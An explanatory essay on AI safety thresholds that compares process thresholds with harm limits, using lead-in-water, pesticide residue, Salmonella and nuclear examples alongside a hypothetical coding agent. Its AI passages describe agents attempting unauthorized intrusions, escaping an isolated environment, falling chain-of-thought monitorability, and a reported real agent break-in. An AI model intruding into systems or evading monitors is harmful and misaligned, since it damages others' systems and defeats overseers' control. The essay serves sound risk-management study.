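# AI safety thresholds: detecting failures of control or limiting harm

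## What can a safety threshold be made to show?

A safety threshold specifies a quantity to measure, a value of that quantity, and an action to take when the quantity crosses that value. Regulators set thresholds for drinking water, aircraft and pesticide residues. AI developers and lawmakers have recently begun to set them for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

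A safety threshold can be designed to detect a failure of control or to limit harm. The first kind, a process threshold, is set so that crossing it shows that a safety control has stopped working as intended, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The second, a harm limit, is set so that staying below it keeps expected harm at or under a level that society has agreed to tolerate. Food and chemical regulators use both and keep them separate, calling them compliance-based and health-based thresholds. People who write thresholds for AI often don't say which kind they mean.

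### Quantity, value, action

The rule for lead in American tap water is a real example in which all three parts are explicit. The quantity is the concentration of lead in tap samples from certain homes, including those that still have lead service lines (the pipes that join a house to the water main). The value is 15 parts per billion, and a water system crosses the threshold when more than one in ten samples exceed it. The system must then take steps such as educating the public and replacing lead pipes. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in *What do you mean when you say the action level has been exceeded...?* that this "action level" is a measure of how well the system's corrosion treatment works, not a standard for a safe level of lead in a home. It is therefore a process threshold, since lead enters the water when pipes corrode and many high samples mean that the treatment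 isn't working properly. The value can also be revised. EPA lowered it to 10 parts per billion in its 2024 rule, though the agency's public explanations still gave 15 in 2026.

AI safety thresholds sometimes name a quantity to measure but set no limit on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer that scored the risk remaining after its safeguards on a scale up to 64, but set no score that this risk had to stay below. The reviewers suggested adding one.

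It is harder to agree on what a company should do when it breaches a threshold. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements in the autumn of 2024. Most agreed that the company should disclose the breach publicly and inform key stakeholders, but they did not agree on what else it should do.

Aviation has the standard example of a harm limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours, which *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts to one per 114,155 years of continuous flying. This figure limits harm itself, so a breach would mean that aircraft crash too often, but it would not show which part or procedure was to blame. Writers on AI call a harm limit a risk threshold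 when they state it as a probability of harm of a given size.

### A coding agent with one threshold of each kind

Suppose a company sells an AI coding agent, a frontier model that writes and runs software for users, and its customers open 100 million sessions a year. The company relies on two controls. First, the agent works in an isolated environment, a computer that can reach other machines only through routes the company has opened. Second, a monitor, which is a separate program and often an AI model itself, reads what the agent does and flags sessions that look like violations. The company stops every flagged session. It worries about serious unauthorized intrusions, in which the agent breaks into someone else's computer system and does real damage.

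The agent is invented, but in July 2026 OpenAI's real agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI thinks its monitoring system would probably have caught the activity if the system had been running.

The worked example in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) is an invented AI company whose process threshold is a minimum catch rate of 95%. The catch rate is the share of violations, real or planted, that a monitor flags. Planted violations matter because nobody has a full list of the real ones that the monitor missed. An evaluator tests the company's monitors with synthetic attacks on a schedule. OpenAI does something similar with recorded and simulated incidents, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies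 strengthen internal safety evaluations*. If the catch rate falls below 95%, the invented company opens an investigation and accepts no new sessions until it has repaired the monitor.

Its harm limit is one expected serious intrusion a year. "Expected" means a long-run average from a model of the risk, so an expected 0.2 a year is about one intrusion every five years. If the estimate rises above one, the company cuts the number of sessions or withdraws the agent until the estimate comes down.

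### Four combinations

A control can be working or failing, and harm can be below or above the tolerated level, which makes four cases. To put numbers on them, assume that of the agent's intrusion attempts that the monitor misses, one in a hundred gets out of the isolated environment and does serious damage.

| Case | Attempts a year | Catch rate | Expected serious intrusions a year | Process threshold (at least 95%) | Harm limit (at most 1) |
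|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control working, harm below | 100 | 97% | 0.03 | Met | Met |
| Control failing, harm below | 100 | 80% | 0.2 | Breached | Met |
| Control working, harm above | 10,000 | 97% | 3 | Met | Breached |
| Control failing, harm above | 10,000 | 80% | 20 | Breached | Breached |

When the control fails but harm stays low, the monitor misses 20 attempts a year, up from 3. Harm stays low because the agent rarely attempts anything and the isolated environment stops nearly all of what the monitor misses. The breach of the process threshold reveals that one of the company's two controls has weakened badly. The incident log would hardly show this, because at an expected 0.2 intrusions a year, about four years in five pass without one.

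In the reverse case, which is more uncomfortable, harm rises even though nothing has broken. The monitor still catches 97% of attempts, but a new version of the model attempts intrusions a hundred times as often, so 300 attempts get past the monitor and three of them do serious damage. A company that watched only its catch rate would see no change. Lead in drinking water presents the same problem. A water system whose samples all come in at 9 parts per billion meets even the stricter action level, but EPA's *Lead in Drinking Water* gives zero as the level with no likely health effects.

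When both thresholds are breached at once, the two breaches require different work. Engineers can use the catch rate to decide where to start. Restoring the monitor to 97% would end the catch-rate breach, but expected intrusions would fall only from 20 to 3, which is still three times the limit.

Even the case with no breach depends on the planted violations resembling real ones and on the one-in-a-hundred figure holding for the attempts that the monitor misses. The second assumption may well be false, because an agent skilled enough to get past a monitor is plausibly better than average at escaping an isolated environment.

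Most of the missed attempts in the table end as near misses, unwanted events that caused no loss but could have. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a set of escalation criteria on ten real AI incidents. One was an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. On a five-level scale, they rated the harm it did at 2 to 3 and the harm it could have done, if someone had exploited it, at 4 to 5. Such an event is direct evidence about whether the controls work. It counts for little in a tally of harm done, although a careful estimate of expected harm would draw on it.

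A catch rate can also drop without anyone touching the monitor. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and it depends on the model as much as on the monitor. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, in a text called the chain of thought. Davies and Bearman list five conditions for monitoring it:

- the model has to need the text for complex reasoning
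- the text has to be readable
- it has to reflect the computation that the model actually performed
- the monitor has to catch the harmful behaviour in it
- reading it has to add something to watching the model's actions alone

They call the monitor's detection rate a lagging indicator, because a model can score well on readability and faithfulness and still evade the monitor. The conditions are becoming harder to meet. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". A company could therefore move from the first row of the table to the second as soon as it switches to a new model.

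### Capability thresholds measure hazard

AI developers mostly use neither of these kinds. In February 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, named capability thresholds as the most common type in developers' safety frameworks. A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model at which its developer must add safeguards or stop. It measures hazard, the potential of a thing to cause harm before anyone counts the controls around it. (Mylius follows a school of safety engineering that uses "hazard" more widely, for any state of the whole system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions.)

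For the coding agent, a capability threshold might be a score on a test of hacking skill. The model could have the same score in all four rows of the table. The rows differ in how often the agent attempts an intrusion and how often the monitor notices, and a skill test measures neither. The Frontier Model Forum concedes part of this, warning that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after release. It defends them on practical grounds, since a developer can measure what a model can do more easily than estimate the probability of a disaster with no historical record.

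Writers use "capability threshold" in different ways, which causes some confusion. Schuett and colleagues define it by a model's capabilities together with adequate safeguards, and note that others mean the capabilities alone. They use "red line" only for a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, and add that this term has no settled definition either.

Campos and colleagues offer a fictional rule that combines all three kinds of number. If a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, its developer must maintain a stated level of security against theft of the model, to keep the yearly risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1%. The Cybench score is a key risk indicator, a measurable proxy for the size of a risk. The security level is a key control indicator, a proxy for how well the developer is controlling that risk, as is the coding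 agent's catch rate. The 1% is the harm limit. They admit that drawing such links with numbers "remains challenging", but without those links no one can relate a test score to a harm limit.

A developer whose model passes a capability threshold has to show that its controls are good enough. One way is to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A catch rate could be part of that evidence.

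### Goals, limits and triggers

Two thresholds on the same measure can have different consequences when crossed. A threshold can be a goal, which people work towards without penalty for falling short, or a limit, which must not be crossed. It can also be a trigger, where crossing it starts an inquiry or a repair but doesn't determine whether the result is acceptable.

American rules on lead in drinking water separate these roles unusually clearly. EPA sets an unenforceable health goal of zero for lead because it knows of no safe level of exposure. Most drinking water rules also set an enforceable health-based limit. The lead rule has none, as the Congressional Research Service's *Addressing Lead in Drinking Water* points out, and relies instead on required treatment and the action level of 15 parts per billion, which serves as a trigger.

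The same number can serve as a goal, a limit or a trigger. If "zero serious intrusions" is a goal for the coding agent, engineers aim for it. If it is a limit, a single intrusion makes it unlawful to keep running the agent. If it is a trigger, a single intrusion opens an investigation, which might end with the agent back in service the same week. Gomez and colleagues cite a trigger of this kind in international health rules, which require states to notify the World Health Organization of even a single smallpox case. Under a zero-tolerance rule, any detected instance, however small, counts as a breach. How harsh the rule is depends largely on whether a breach forbids something or starts an inquiry.

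The kind of threshold does not determine its role either. Banks track fraud losses, which are a harm, against a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues want AI regulators to do the same for harms that never stop entirely, with an abnormal change in the rate as the trigger. A law could also turn a process threshold into a prohibition by forbidding a company to run a coding agent while its monitor catches less than 95% of planted violations. The name "harm limit" describes how someone chose the value, and a legislature can still require only an inquiry when the limit is exceeded.

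This matters because thresholds would have to guide quite different decisions. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed generally wanted several types of threshold, which might be used separately to decide whether a system needs more scrutiny or more safeguards, whether its development should pause, and whether it can go into use. Some of these decisions come before there is any harm to count. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic put off training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to meet a higher standard of safety and security, and that its chief executive said no incident had prompted the delay. The untrained model had no record of intrusions and no catch rate, so the company could judge only its safeguards and its earlier models. By contrast, the monitor of an agent with 100 million sessions a year can be tested with planted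 violations every week. But no catch rate can determine how many intrusions the public should accept in return for the agent's work.

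## How do food regulators separate compliance limits from health limits?

Food regulators use one number to check whether producers are following the rules and another to decide how much exposure is acceptable. For a pesticide, the process threshold is the maximum residue limit (called a tolerance in the United States), the highest concentration that may legally remain on a particular crop. Regulators derive it from the residue left on crops when farmers follow the product label. The harm limit is the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can swallow every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk. Toxicologists derive it from animal experiments, without considering farming practices.

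### Deriving a residue limit

A pesticide's label sets the dose, the number of treatments and the minimum wait between the last treatment and the harvest. The manufacturer runs field trials under the most intensive use the label allows to measure how much residue lawful use leaves. According to the OECD's *Guidance Document on Crop Field Trials* (2016), the trials should reflect the use that leads to the highest possible residues.

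International limits start with the Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR), an expert panel run by the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). According to FAO's *JMPR Practices in Estimation of Maximum Residue Levels*, the dose in a trial should generally be within 25% of the maximum. The panel normally excludes trials with both too low a dose and too long a wait, because together these could lead it to underestimate residues.

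Each independent trial contributes one residue value. A spreadsheet from the OECD then works out three candidates and proposes the largest as the limit:

- the highest residue in any trial
- the mean of the residues plus four standard deviations
- three times the mean, times a correction factor

The first candidate ensures that the limit is never lower than a residue that lawful use has already produced. The second allows for variation between fields. The third guards against underestimating that variation when a handful of trials happen to give similar results. If the standard deviation is less than half the mean, three times the mean is larger than the mean plus four standard deviations, so the rule in effect assumes a standard deviation of at least half the mean. The correction factor is 1 minus two-thirds of the share of trials in which the residue was too small to measure. If it was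 too small in every trial, the proposed limit is the lowest concentration the laboratory can measure reliably.

In an invented example, eight trials give residues of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.50 milligrams per kilogram. The mean is 0.225 and the standard deviation is about 0.129. The three candidates for the limit are therefore 0.50 (the highest residue), 0.74 (the mean plus four standard deviations) and 0.675 (three times the mean). The calculator uses the largest, 0.74, before rounding, which is about 1.5 times the highest residue and more than three times the mean.

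OECD designed the calculator to produce limits near the 95th percentile of the residues from lawful use, and to err on the high side. Small data sets make this hard. FAO says six to eight trials are most common, and that with eight there is roughly a one-in-four chance that the limit falls below the 95th percentile. Ideally, it says, there would be 15 to 20 trials. The United States and Canada use the same tool, according to EPA's *OECD Maximum Residue Limit Calculator*, but a human reviewer who knows the crop and the chemical makes the final decision.

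A limit set this way detects misuse imperfectly. If it sat exactly on the 95th percentile, one lot in twenty from growers who lawfully used the maximum dose would exceed it. The opposite error, missing actual misuse, is probably larger. Residues rise roughly in proportion to the dose, a relationship OECD accepts for trials at 0.3 to 4 times the authorized rate. In the example, a grower who sprayed an average field with triple the legal dose would leave 0.675 milligrams per kilogram and pass. The same is true whenever every residue is measurable, because one of the three candidates for the limit is then three times the mean. A residue limit therefore catches gross misuse, and misuse on fields where residues already run high, but misses much of the rest.

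### Deriving an acceptable intake

Toxicologists feed animals different daily doses of a chemical and look for the highest dose at which nothing bad happens. This is the no-observed-adverse-effect level. They divide it by a safety factor, which Stone and Sandahl (2022), in *Demystifying Pesticide Residues*, say is often 100. By convention, a factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than the test animals, and another ten for some people being more sensitive than others:

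acceptable daily intake = no-observed-adverse-effect level ÷ 100

DDT, an insecticide that most countries have banned from farming, is an example of this calculation. In 2000 the Joint Meeting took 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day as the no-effect level, based on studies of development in rats, and divided it by 100 to get 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. The panel calls this a "provisional tolerable daily intake" because DDT now reaches food mainly as a contaminant, but it derived the number in the usual way.

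A health limit is hard to confirm by counting sick people. Eaton, Goldstein and Henifin (2025), in *Reference Guide on Toxicology*, give one in a thousand to one in a million as examples of acceptable risk levels, and note that such levels are usually well below what epidemiology can measure. The factor of 100 is a reasonable convention with a long record, used in place of data that would be very hard to get.

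Many pesticide breakdown products have no animal studies. For these, the Joint Meeting compares people's exposure with a very low default value, which is 0.0025 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day for substances whose structure suggests they could damage DNA. Exposure to one untested breakdown product of the insecticide pymetrozine exceeded the defaults that applied to it, and FAO records that the Joint Meeting drew no conclusion about it. Exceeding the defaults meant only that the Joint Meeting could not rule out a problem without more data.

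### DDT in carrots

Carrots take up DDT that earlier generations of farmers left in the soil. Regulators can't use field trials to set a limit for a pesticide that farmers no longer use, so the Joint Meeting uses routine food monitoring. According to FAO, it recommended a limit of 0.2 milligrams per kilogram for carrots in 1993. Of more than 800 imported samples, only two exceeded that level, at 0.4 and 0.5, and both were among the four samples that one country reported. The Joint Meeting deliberately set the limit below these results because DDT in soil declines over time and the limit was meant to fit what carrots normally contain.

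Now suppose that a person who weighs 60 kilograms eats 100 grams of the worst carrots every day.

| | Amount | Limit | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDT in the carrots | 0.5 mg per kg of carrots | 0.2 mg per kg | 250% |
| DDT the person takes in from them | 0.05 mg a day | 0.6 mg a day | 8% |

The carrots contain two and a half times the legal limit of DDT, while the person eating them takes in about 8% of the tolerable amount from them. Both results are correct, although they differ widely. To reach the health limit on carrots alone, the person would have to eat 1.2 kilograms of the worst carrots every day for life. Meat and other foods also contain DDT, so the person's total intake is higher than 8%.

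The high residue also doesn't show whether the DDT came from old contamination or illegal spraying. FAO recommends follow-up studies when monitoring finds high residues, partly to find out which.

Swarthout, in *Maximum Residue Limits*, compares residue limits to speed limits. Driving 65 in a 60 zone breaks the law but doesn't mean the car will crash. He works for Bayer, which sells pesticides, so he has an interest in reassuring people about residues, but the independent sources and the carrot calculation support his comparison. Breaches can still matter to health. How much they matter depends on how far exposure from the chemical's normal uses falls below its intake limit, which varies by pesticide.

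### The check that connects the two limits

Stone and Sandahl explain that regulators can grant a residue limit only if total dietary exposure stays below the health limits. For long-term exposure, the Joint Meeting multiplies the median residue from the trials on each crop by how much of that crop people eat, adds the results for all crops, and compares the total with the acceptable daily intake. For short-term exposure, it uses the highest residue and a large portion, and compares the result with the acute reference dose, a separate limit for a single day.

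If total intake is low enough, the residue limit stays at the value from the field trials. If short-term intake is too high, the Joint Meeting looks for another authorized use of the pesticide that leaves less on the crop, for instance in a country with a lower permitted dose, and derives a lower limit from trials of that use. Regulators can lower a residue limit to protect health, but they never raise one because intake is well below the acceptable amount. When a pesticide's expected intake is 2% of that amount, they don't raise the limit fiftyfold, because farmers following the label don't need a higher one.

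In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency must find a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from total exposure before it sets a tolerance, its term for a residue limit. So it is a slight oversimplification to say that a residue limit "is not a safety limit", even though the safety finding doesn't determine the tolerance's value.

The two limits may cover different chemicals. Inspectors want to test for a substance that a laboratory can measure cheaply, while toxicologists need to count everything that might do harm. For the insecticide spirotetramat on crops, FAO lists two compounds for checking compliance and five for estimating intake. The limits can also apply to different parts of the food. The compliance limit for bananas applies to the whole fruit, including the peel, so it can look alarmingly high even when the part people eat contains almost no residue.

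Once limits are in force, European authorities assess compliance and health risk separately. EFSA (2026), the European Food Safety Authority's report on food tested in 2024, gives a non-compliance rate of 1.8% for the 86,449 samples in national control programmes. It also estimates how likely people are to exceed the health-based values. According to the agency's public summary, *Pesticide residues in food*, the resulting risk to consumers is low, and national authorities respond to a breach in proportion to the risk. In effect, they return to the intake calculation after a breach before deciding how strongly to act.

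In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can treat food with pesticide residue above the tolerance as adulterated, and the government can seize it. The same applies if no American tolerance exists for the residue, even if the farmer used the pesticide lawfully in another country. According to Stone and Sandahl, the agency found breaches in 11.6% of imported samples and 3.2% of domestic ones in 2020. Some of that gap may reflect missing American tolerances more than careless farming.

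### Two European criteria for Salmonella

European law defines the two kinds of limit separately for bacteria in food. Under Regulation 2073/2005, a process hygiene criterion indicates whether production is working acceptably, and if it is breached, the producer must correct the process. This criterion does not apply to food already on the market. A food safety criterion determines whether a batch is acceptable for sale, and if it is breached, the producer must withdraw or recall the batch.

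Chicken has both a process criterion and a food safety criterion for Salmonella. The process criterion applies at the slaughterhouse and allows up to five positive results in 50 samples of neck skin. If there are more, the operator must improve slaughter hygiene and review its process controls, the origin of the birds and the precautions against disease on the farms that supplied them. Failing this criterion does not by itself bar the meat from sale. The food safety criterion applies to fresh chicken on the market and requires five samples to all be free of two types of Salmonella, Enteritidis and Typhimurium. A batch that fails before it reaches the shops can still be treated to eliminate the bacteria, for example by cooking.

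When the slaughterhouse test finds any Salmonella, the laboratory must identify the type to check whether it is one of the two covered by the food safety criterion. The routine process check therefore also gives an early indication of whether the product is fit for sale.

### Supreme Beef: a process threshold that couldn't isolate the process

The United States tried to give regulators the power to close plants that failed a similar test, but the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit rejected that power in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (Higginbotham, 2001).

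In 1996 the Department of Agriculture (USDA) began requiring meat plants to have a plan for controlling harmful bacteria. To check that the plans worked, it tested finished products for Salmonella. The passing mark for raw ground beef was 7.5% of samples positive, which the department had calculated from the national prevalence of Salmonella in that product. This figure reflected what the industry was achieving and included no estimate of how many people would fall ill at that level. A plant that failed three consecutive sets of tests would lose its federal inspectors and have to close, because meat cannot legally be sold without passing inspection.

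Supreme Beef, a meat grinder in Texas, started its control plan in June 1998, and testing began that November. In the first set, 47% of samples were positive, and in the second, in spring 1999, 20.8% were. The company objected that its own tests on parallel samples had found 7.5%, a passing result, but the department rejected the appeal. The department agreed to postpone the third set after the company committed to installing a source of very hot water on its cutting lines, but withdrew the extension when it learned that the company was only considering the installation.

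Five weeks into the third set, in the autumn of 1999, the department told Supreme Beef that it would fail again. The company promised to reach 7.5% within 180 days but did not explain how. It sued on the day the inspectors were due to leave. A district court blocked the closure, and the appeals court affirmed in December 2001. The company was in bankruptcy by then.

Supreme Beef argued that the problem wasn't hygiene at its plant. It said the Salmonella had come in with the beef trimmings it bought, which carried more of the bacteria than other cuts. USDA didn't dispute this, but argued that a grinder should still control what it buys.

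The law USDA relied on allowed it to reject meat prepared under "insanitary conditions" through which the meat might have been "rendered injurious to health". Higginbotham read "rendered" to mean that the harmful change had to happen inside the plant. USDA accepted that a high test result could come from poor controls or from unusually contaminated raw material, and the law covered only poor controls. The test measured only the meat leaving the plant, so it couldn't distinguish between the two causes.

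In a hypothetical example, one grinding plant buys meat with 45% of samples positive and ships it at 47%, while another buys meat at 1% and ships it at 7%. The first plant fails and the second passes, although the second added more contamination.

The court's second reason was that ordinary cooking kills Salmonella. Under the case law, its presence in raw beef therefore did not make the beef "injurious to health", and shops could lawfully sell it. The spread of Salmonella from other meat inside the grinder could not alone meet the legal definition either. USDA might have argued that Salmonella indicated more dangerous bacteria, but according to the court it never claimed such a correlation.

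The decision did not bar regulators from testing the product to judge conditions in the plant. Higginbotham wrote that the standard failed because it regulated the purchase of raw materials, not because it measured a bacterium that was legal to sell. He distinguished an earlier case in which another appeals court had read the same words in a different law to allow a rule requiring smoked fish to be heated and salted to prevent botulism. The bacteria in that case had also arrived with the raw material, but the rule governed how the plant processed the fish.

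In a footnote he pointed to what I think was the underlying problem. When USDA issued the standard, it said openly that it wanted to reduce Salmonella on meat nationwide, which is a public health aim. It had no authority to limit Salmonella for that purpose, so in court it defended the number as evidence about plant conditions. The number was poor evidence of those conditions. It might have been better evidence if inspectors had compared incoming with outgoing meat, though the objection about cooking would have remained.

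The company with the coding agent would make the same mistake if it judged its monitor by how many violations got past it, since that number also depends on how many the model attempts. A tester who plants the violations knows how many there were and can calculate the share that the monitor missed.

USDA kept the Salmonella test after losing the power to close plants for failing it. Food Engineering's *USDA to continue testing for Salmonella* reports that a second failed set would now lead to an immediate, in-depth review of the plant's food safety systems. USDA can use that review to find out whether the contamination came from the plant or from its suppliers.

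### Who sets each limit, and when it changes

| Limit | Who sets it | What a breach shows | What follows | What changes the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide residue limit | Pesticide regulators, from field trials | Probable misuse, or a use with no approval in that market | Seizure, or action in proportion to risk | A new authorized use or better trials |
| Acceptable daily intake | Toxicologists, mostly from animal studies | Exposure is eating into the safety margin | Regulators refuse or restrict uses | New evidence of toxicity |
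| Process hygiene criterion | EU lawmakers, from what well-run plants achieve | Production is not working acceptably | The producer corrects the process | Better practice in the industry |
| Food safety criterion | EU lawmakers, from the risk to consumers | The batch is unacceptable | Withdrawal or recall | New evidence about the risk |

The division of labour is less clear than it looks in the table. For example, toxicology can't determine how often lawful producers may exceed the limit, so someone has to decide. For contaminants such as DDT, FAO notes that there is no internationally agreed rate of acceptable violations, though the Joint Meeting generally regards 0.5% to 1% or more as too many. Setting the limit requires a compromise, because a lower limit lets less residue through but blocks more trade. FAO leaves that compromise to the officials who manage the risk and says it is not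 a scientific matter for the panel to decide.

Residue limits are based on farming practice. The Joint Meeting won't lower a limit just because a few new trials show less residue, unless the authorized use has changed or the original trials were inadequate. For DDT and similar contaminants, it recommends reviewing the limits about every five years because the amounts in the environment keep falling.

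Process limits for bacteria can become stricter on a timetable. In 2018, the EU introduced a process hygiene criterion for Campylobacter, another bacterium found on chicken. It initially allowed 20 of 50 samples to exceed a set count. The number allowed fell to 15 in 2020 and 10 in 2025, while the count stayed the same. Lawmakers were requiring better slaughter hygiene in steps that the industry could manage.

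A health limit can change without any change in how food is grown or processed. If toxicologists find that a pesticide does damage at half the dose they had thought safe, they halve the acceptable intake, and regulators have to check every residue limit for that pesticide against the new figure. Regulators may then withdraw approval for its use on some crops, even if no grower has ever exceeded the old limit.

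## Can a limit on AI systems bound actual harm?

Toxicologists can base an acceptable daily intake on animal experiments, but nobody can run a comparable experiment on AI catastrophes. A harm limit for AI therefore has to rely on an estimate that is much harder to check. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that such limits, called risk thresholds, are still worth having, though for now mainly as a guide to setting capability thresholds.

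### The case for risk thresholds

Proponents of risk thresholds mainly argue that these thresholds are defined by the harm that matters, such as the probability of a thousand deaths, whereas a capability threshold may restrict a skill that turns out to be harmless. Measuring harm in deaths or dollars also lets a company hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same level of risk. With separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology, it may unknowingly tolerate far more risk from one than from the other.

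A company that sets the tolerated level of risk in advance also can't look at an estimate first and then decide that it is acceptable. And a risk threshold leaves the choice of safeguards open, which is useful while the best safeguards are still changing.

The main objection is that the estimates are unreliable. AI has a short record of incidents, so estimators depend on models and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. A threshold adds to the problem by giving companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest assigning each step of a biological attack, such as acquiring the agent or releasing it, to a different assessor.

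They recommend a compromise in which a company defines a risk threshold, uses it to help set capability thresholds, and then bases its decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Suppose analysts at the coding agent's company estimate that, under the present safeguards, a model scoring above 40% on a hacking test would exceed its risk threshold of one expected serious intrusion a year. The company would set the capability threshold at 40%, and staff deciding whether to release a model would look mainly at its score.

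Under this compromise, Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that its own risk estimates show to be too lax, if the capability brings large benefits or the company has good reasons to distrust the estimates. A risk threshold used this way informs a decision but doesn't bound harm. Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds more weight if risk estimates improved.

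Later work has focused on estimating risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that developers too often stop at capability scores, which are only an input to a risk estimate. They outline a scheme in which regulators require developers to model their risks, independent experts audit the risk models, and regulators compare the results with a preset tolerance before certifying an AI system. This scheme would give risk thresholds a much more direct role than the compromise does.

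A year later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) still listed as unsolved the question of how to tie the criteria for accepting risk to actual harm. The paper argues that capability thresholds make it hard to explain why a particular safeguard is enough, because they often neglect outside factors such as who might want to cause harm.

### From a model to a loss

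A harm limit needs a path from the model to a loss, a probability for each step on the path, a measure of how bad the loss is, and a tolerated level to compare the result with. For the coding agent, the path might look like this:

| Step | Assumed rate | Number a year |
|---|---|---|
| A customer opens a session | | 100,000,000 |
| The agent attempts an intrusion | 1 in 10,000 sessions | 10,000 |
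| The monitor misses the attempt | 3 in 100 attempts | 300 |
| The missed attempt gets out and does serious damage | 1 in 100 missed attempts | 3 |

The result is three times the tolerated level. It depends heavily on the rate in the last row being measured across missed attempts only. Suppose the engineers had instead measured escapes from the isolated environment across all attempts, because those are easier to collect, and had again found one in a hundred. Multiplying the averages would still give 3 intrusions a year, but that figure could be badly wrong.

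Suppose 500 of the 10,000 attempts are skilled and the rest clumsy. The monitor misses 200 of the skilled attempts and 100 of the clumsy ones, or 3% overall. The isolated environment would let out one in five skilled attempts and no clumsy ones, or 1% overall. Both averages match the engineers' figures, but one in five of the 200 missed skilled attempts gets out, so the company should expect 40 serious intrusions a year. Touzet and colleagues criticize published work on quantifying AI risk for tending to overlook such dependencies.

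Where no measurements exist, analysts ask experts. Touzet and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Murray in which cybersecurity experts saw a series of increasingly hard tasks that a language model could solve. The experts then estimated how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete one step of an attack. This turns a test score into a probability, which a company needs to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. Outsiders can't easily check whether the experts were right.

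Measuring severity requires a unit, but some harms have no obvious one. Ziosi and colleagues give discrimination and human rights violations as examples. Even with a unit, a single expected figure can describe very different risks. One expected intrusion a year could mean one intrusion every year, or a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that the agent breaks into a thousand systems at once. Regulators in other industries often set a separate tolerated probability for each number of deaths.

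Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of industries and countries in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from another industry or country.

Shipping regulators calculated how much benefit aviation produces for each death, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applied the ratio to ships. This method would suit AI poorly because revenue doesn't measure benefits such as scientific discoveries.

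### Three million clean trials

Suppose the company ignored the path and simply ran the system many times to see whether anything went wrong. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

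p ≈ 3/n

A thousand clean tests show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which allows for up to about 300,000 failures in 100 million sessions. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million clean trials. If one of them fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so the tester needs about 4.7 million trials with no second failure.

The coding agent's limit of one serious intrusion in 100 million sessions is stricter than one in a million. To demonstrate that the agent meets it, the company would need 300 million sessions without one, which is three years of its entire business. The public would bear the risk during those years, while the company was still measuring it.

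### How aviation and nuclear power support their numbers

Older industries have limits that are just as hard to verify by waiting for failures, such as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires operators to show that the risk of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), and that the risk of a large release of radioactivity is below one in a million.

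| Event | Limit | Clean record that would demonstrate it |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic aircraft failure | 1 per billion flight-hours | 3 billion flight-hours |
| Reactor core damage | 1 per 10,000 reactor-years | 30,000 reactor-years |
| Large radioactive release | 1 per million reactor-years | 3 million reactor-years |
| Serious intrusion by the coding agent | 1 per 100 million sessions | 300 million sessions |

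A country with 100 reactors would need 300 years without core damage to confirm the second limit, and 30,000 years without a large release to confirm the third.

Nuclear engineers calculate these numbers from smaller ones. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the engineers combine fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it, with event trees, which work forwards from an initial fault to its possible outcomes. The result can then be checked mostly with data about individual parts. If three independent safety systems each fail one time in a hundred, all three fail together one time in a million. Engineers can show a rate of one in a hundred with 300 tests without a failure, so 900 tests of the separate systems can replace roughly three million tests of all three together. This holds only if the systems fail independently, and a flood that disables all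 of them at once would make the calculation worthless.

Aviation also has the advantage of a large record measured in flight-hours, which are easy to count, and crashes are hard to overlook. The shipping regulators chose aviation as their reference partly because it had "good statistical data".

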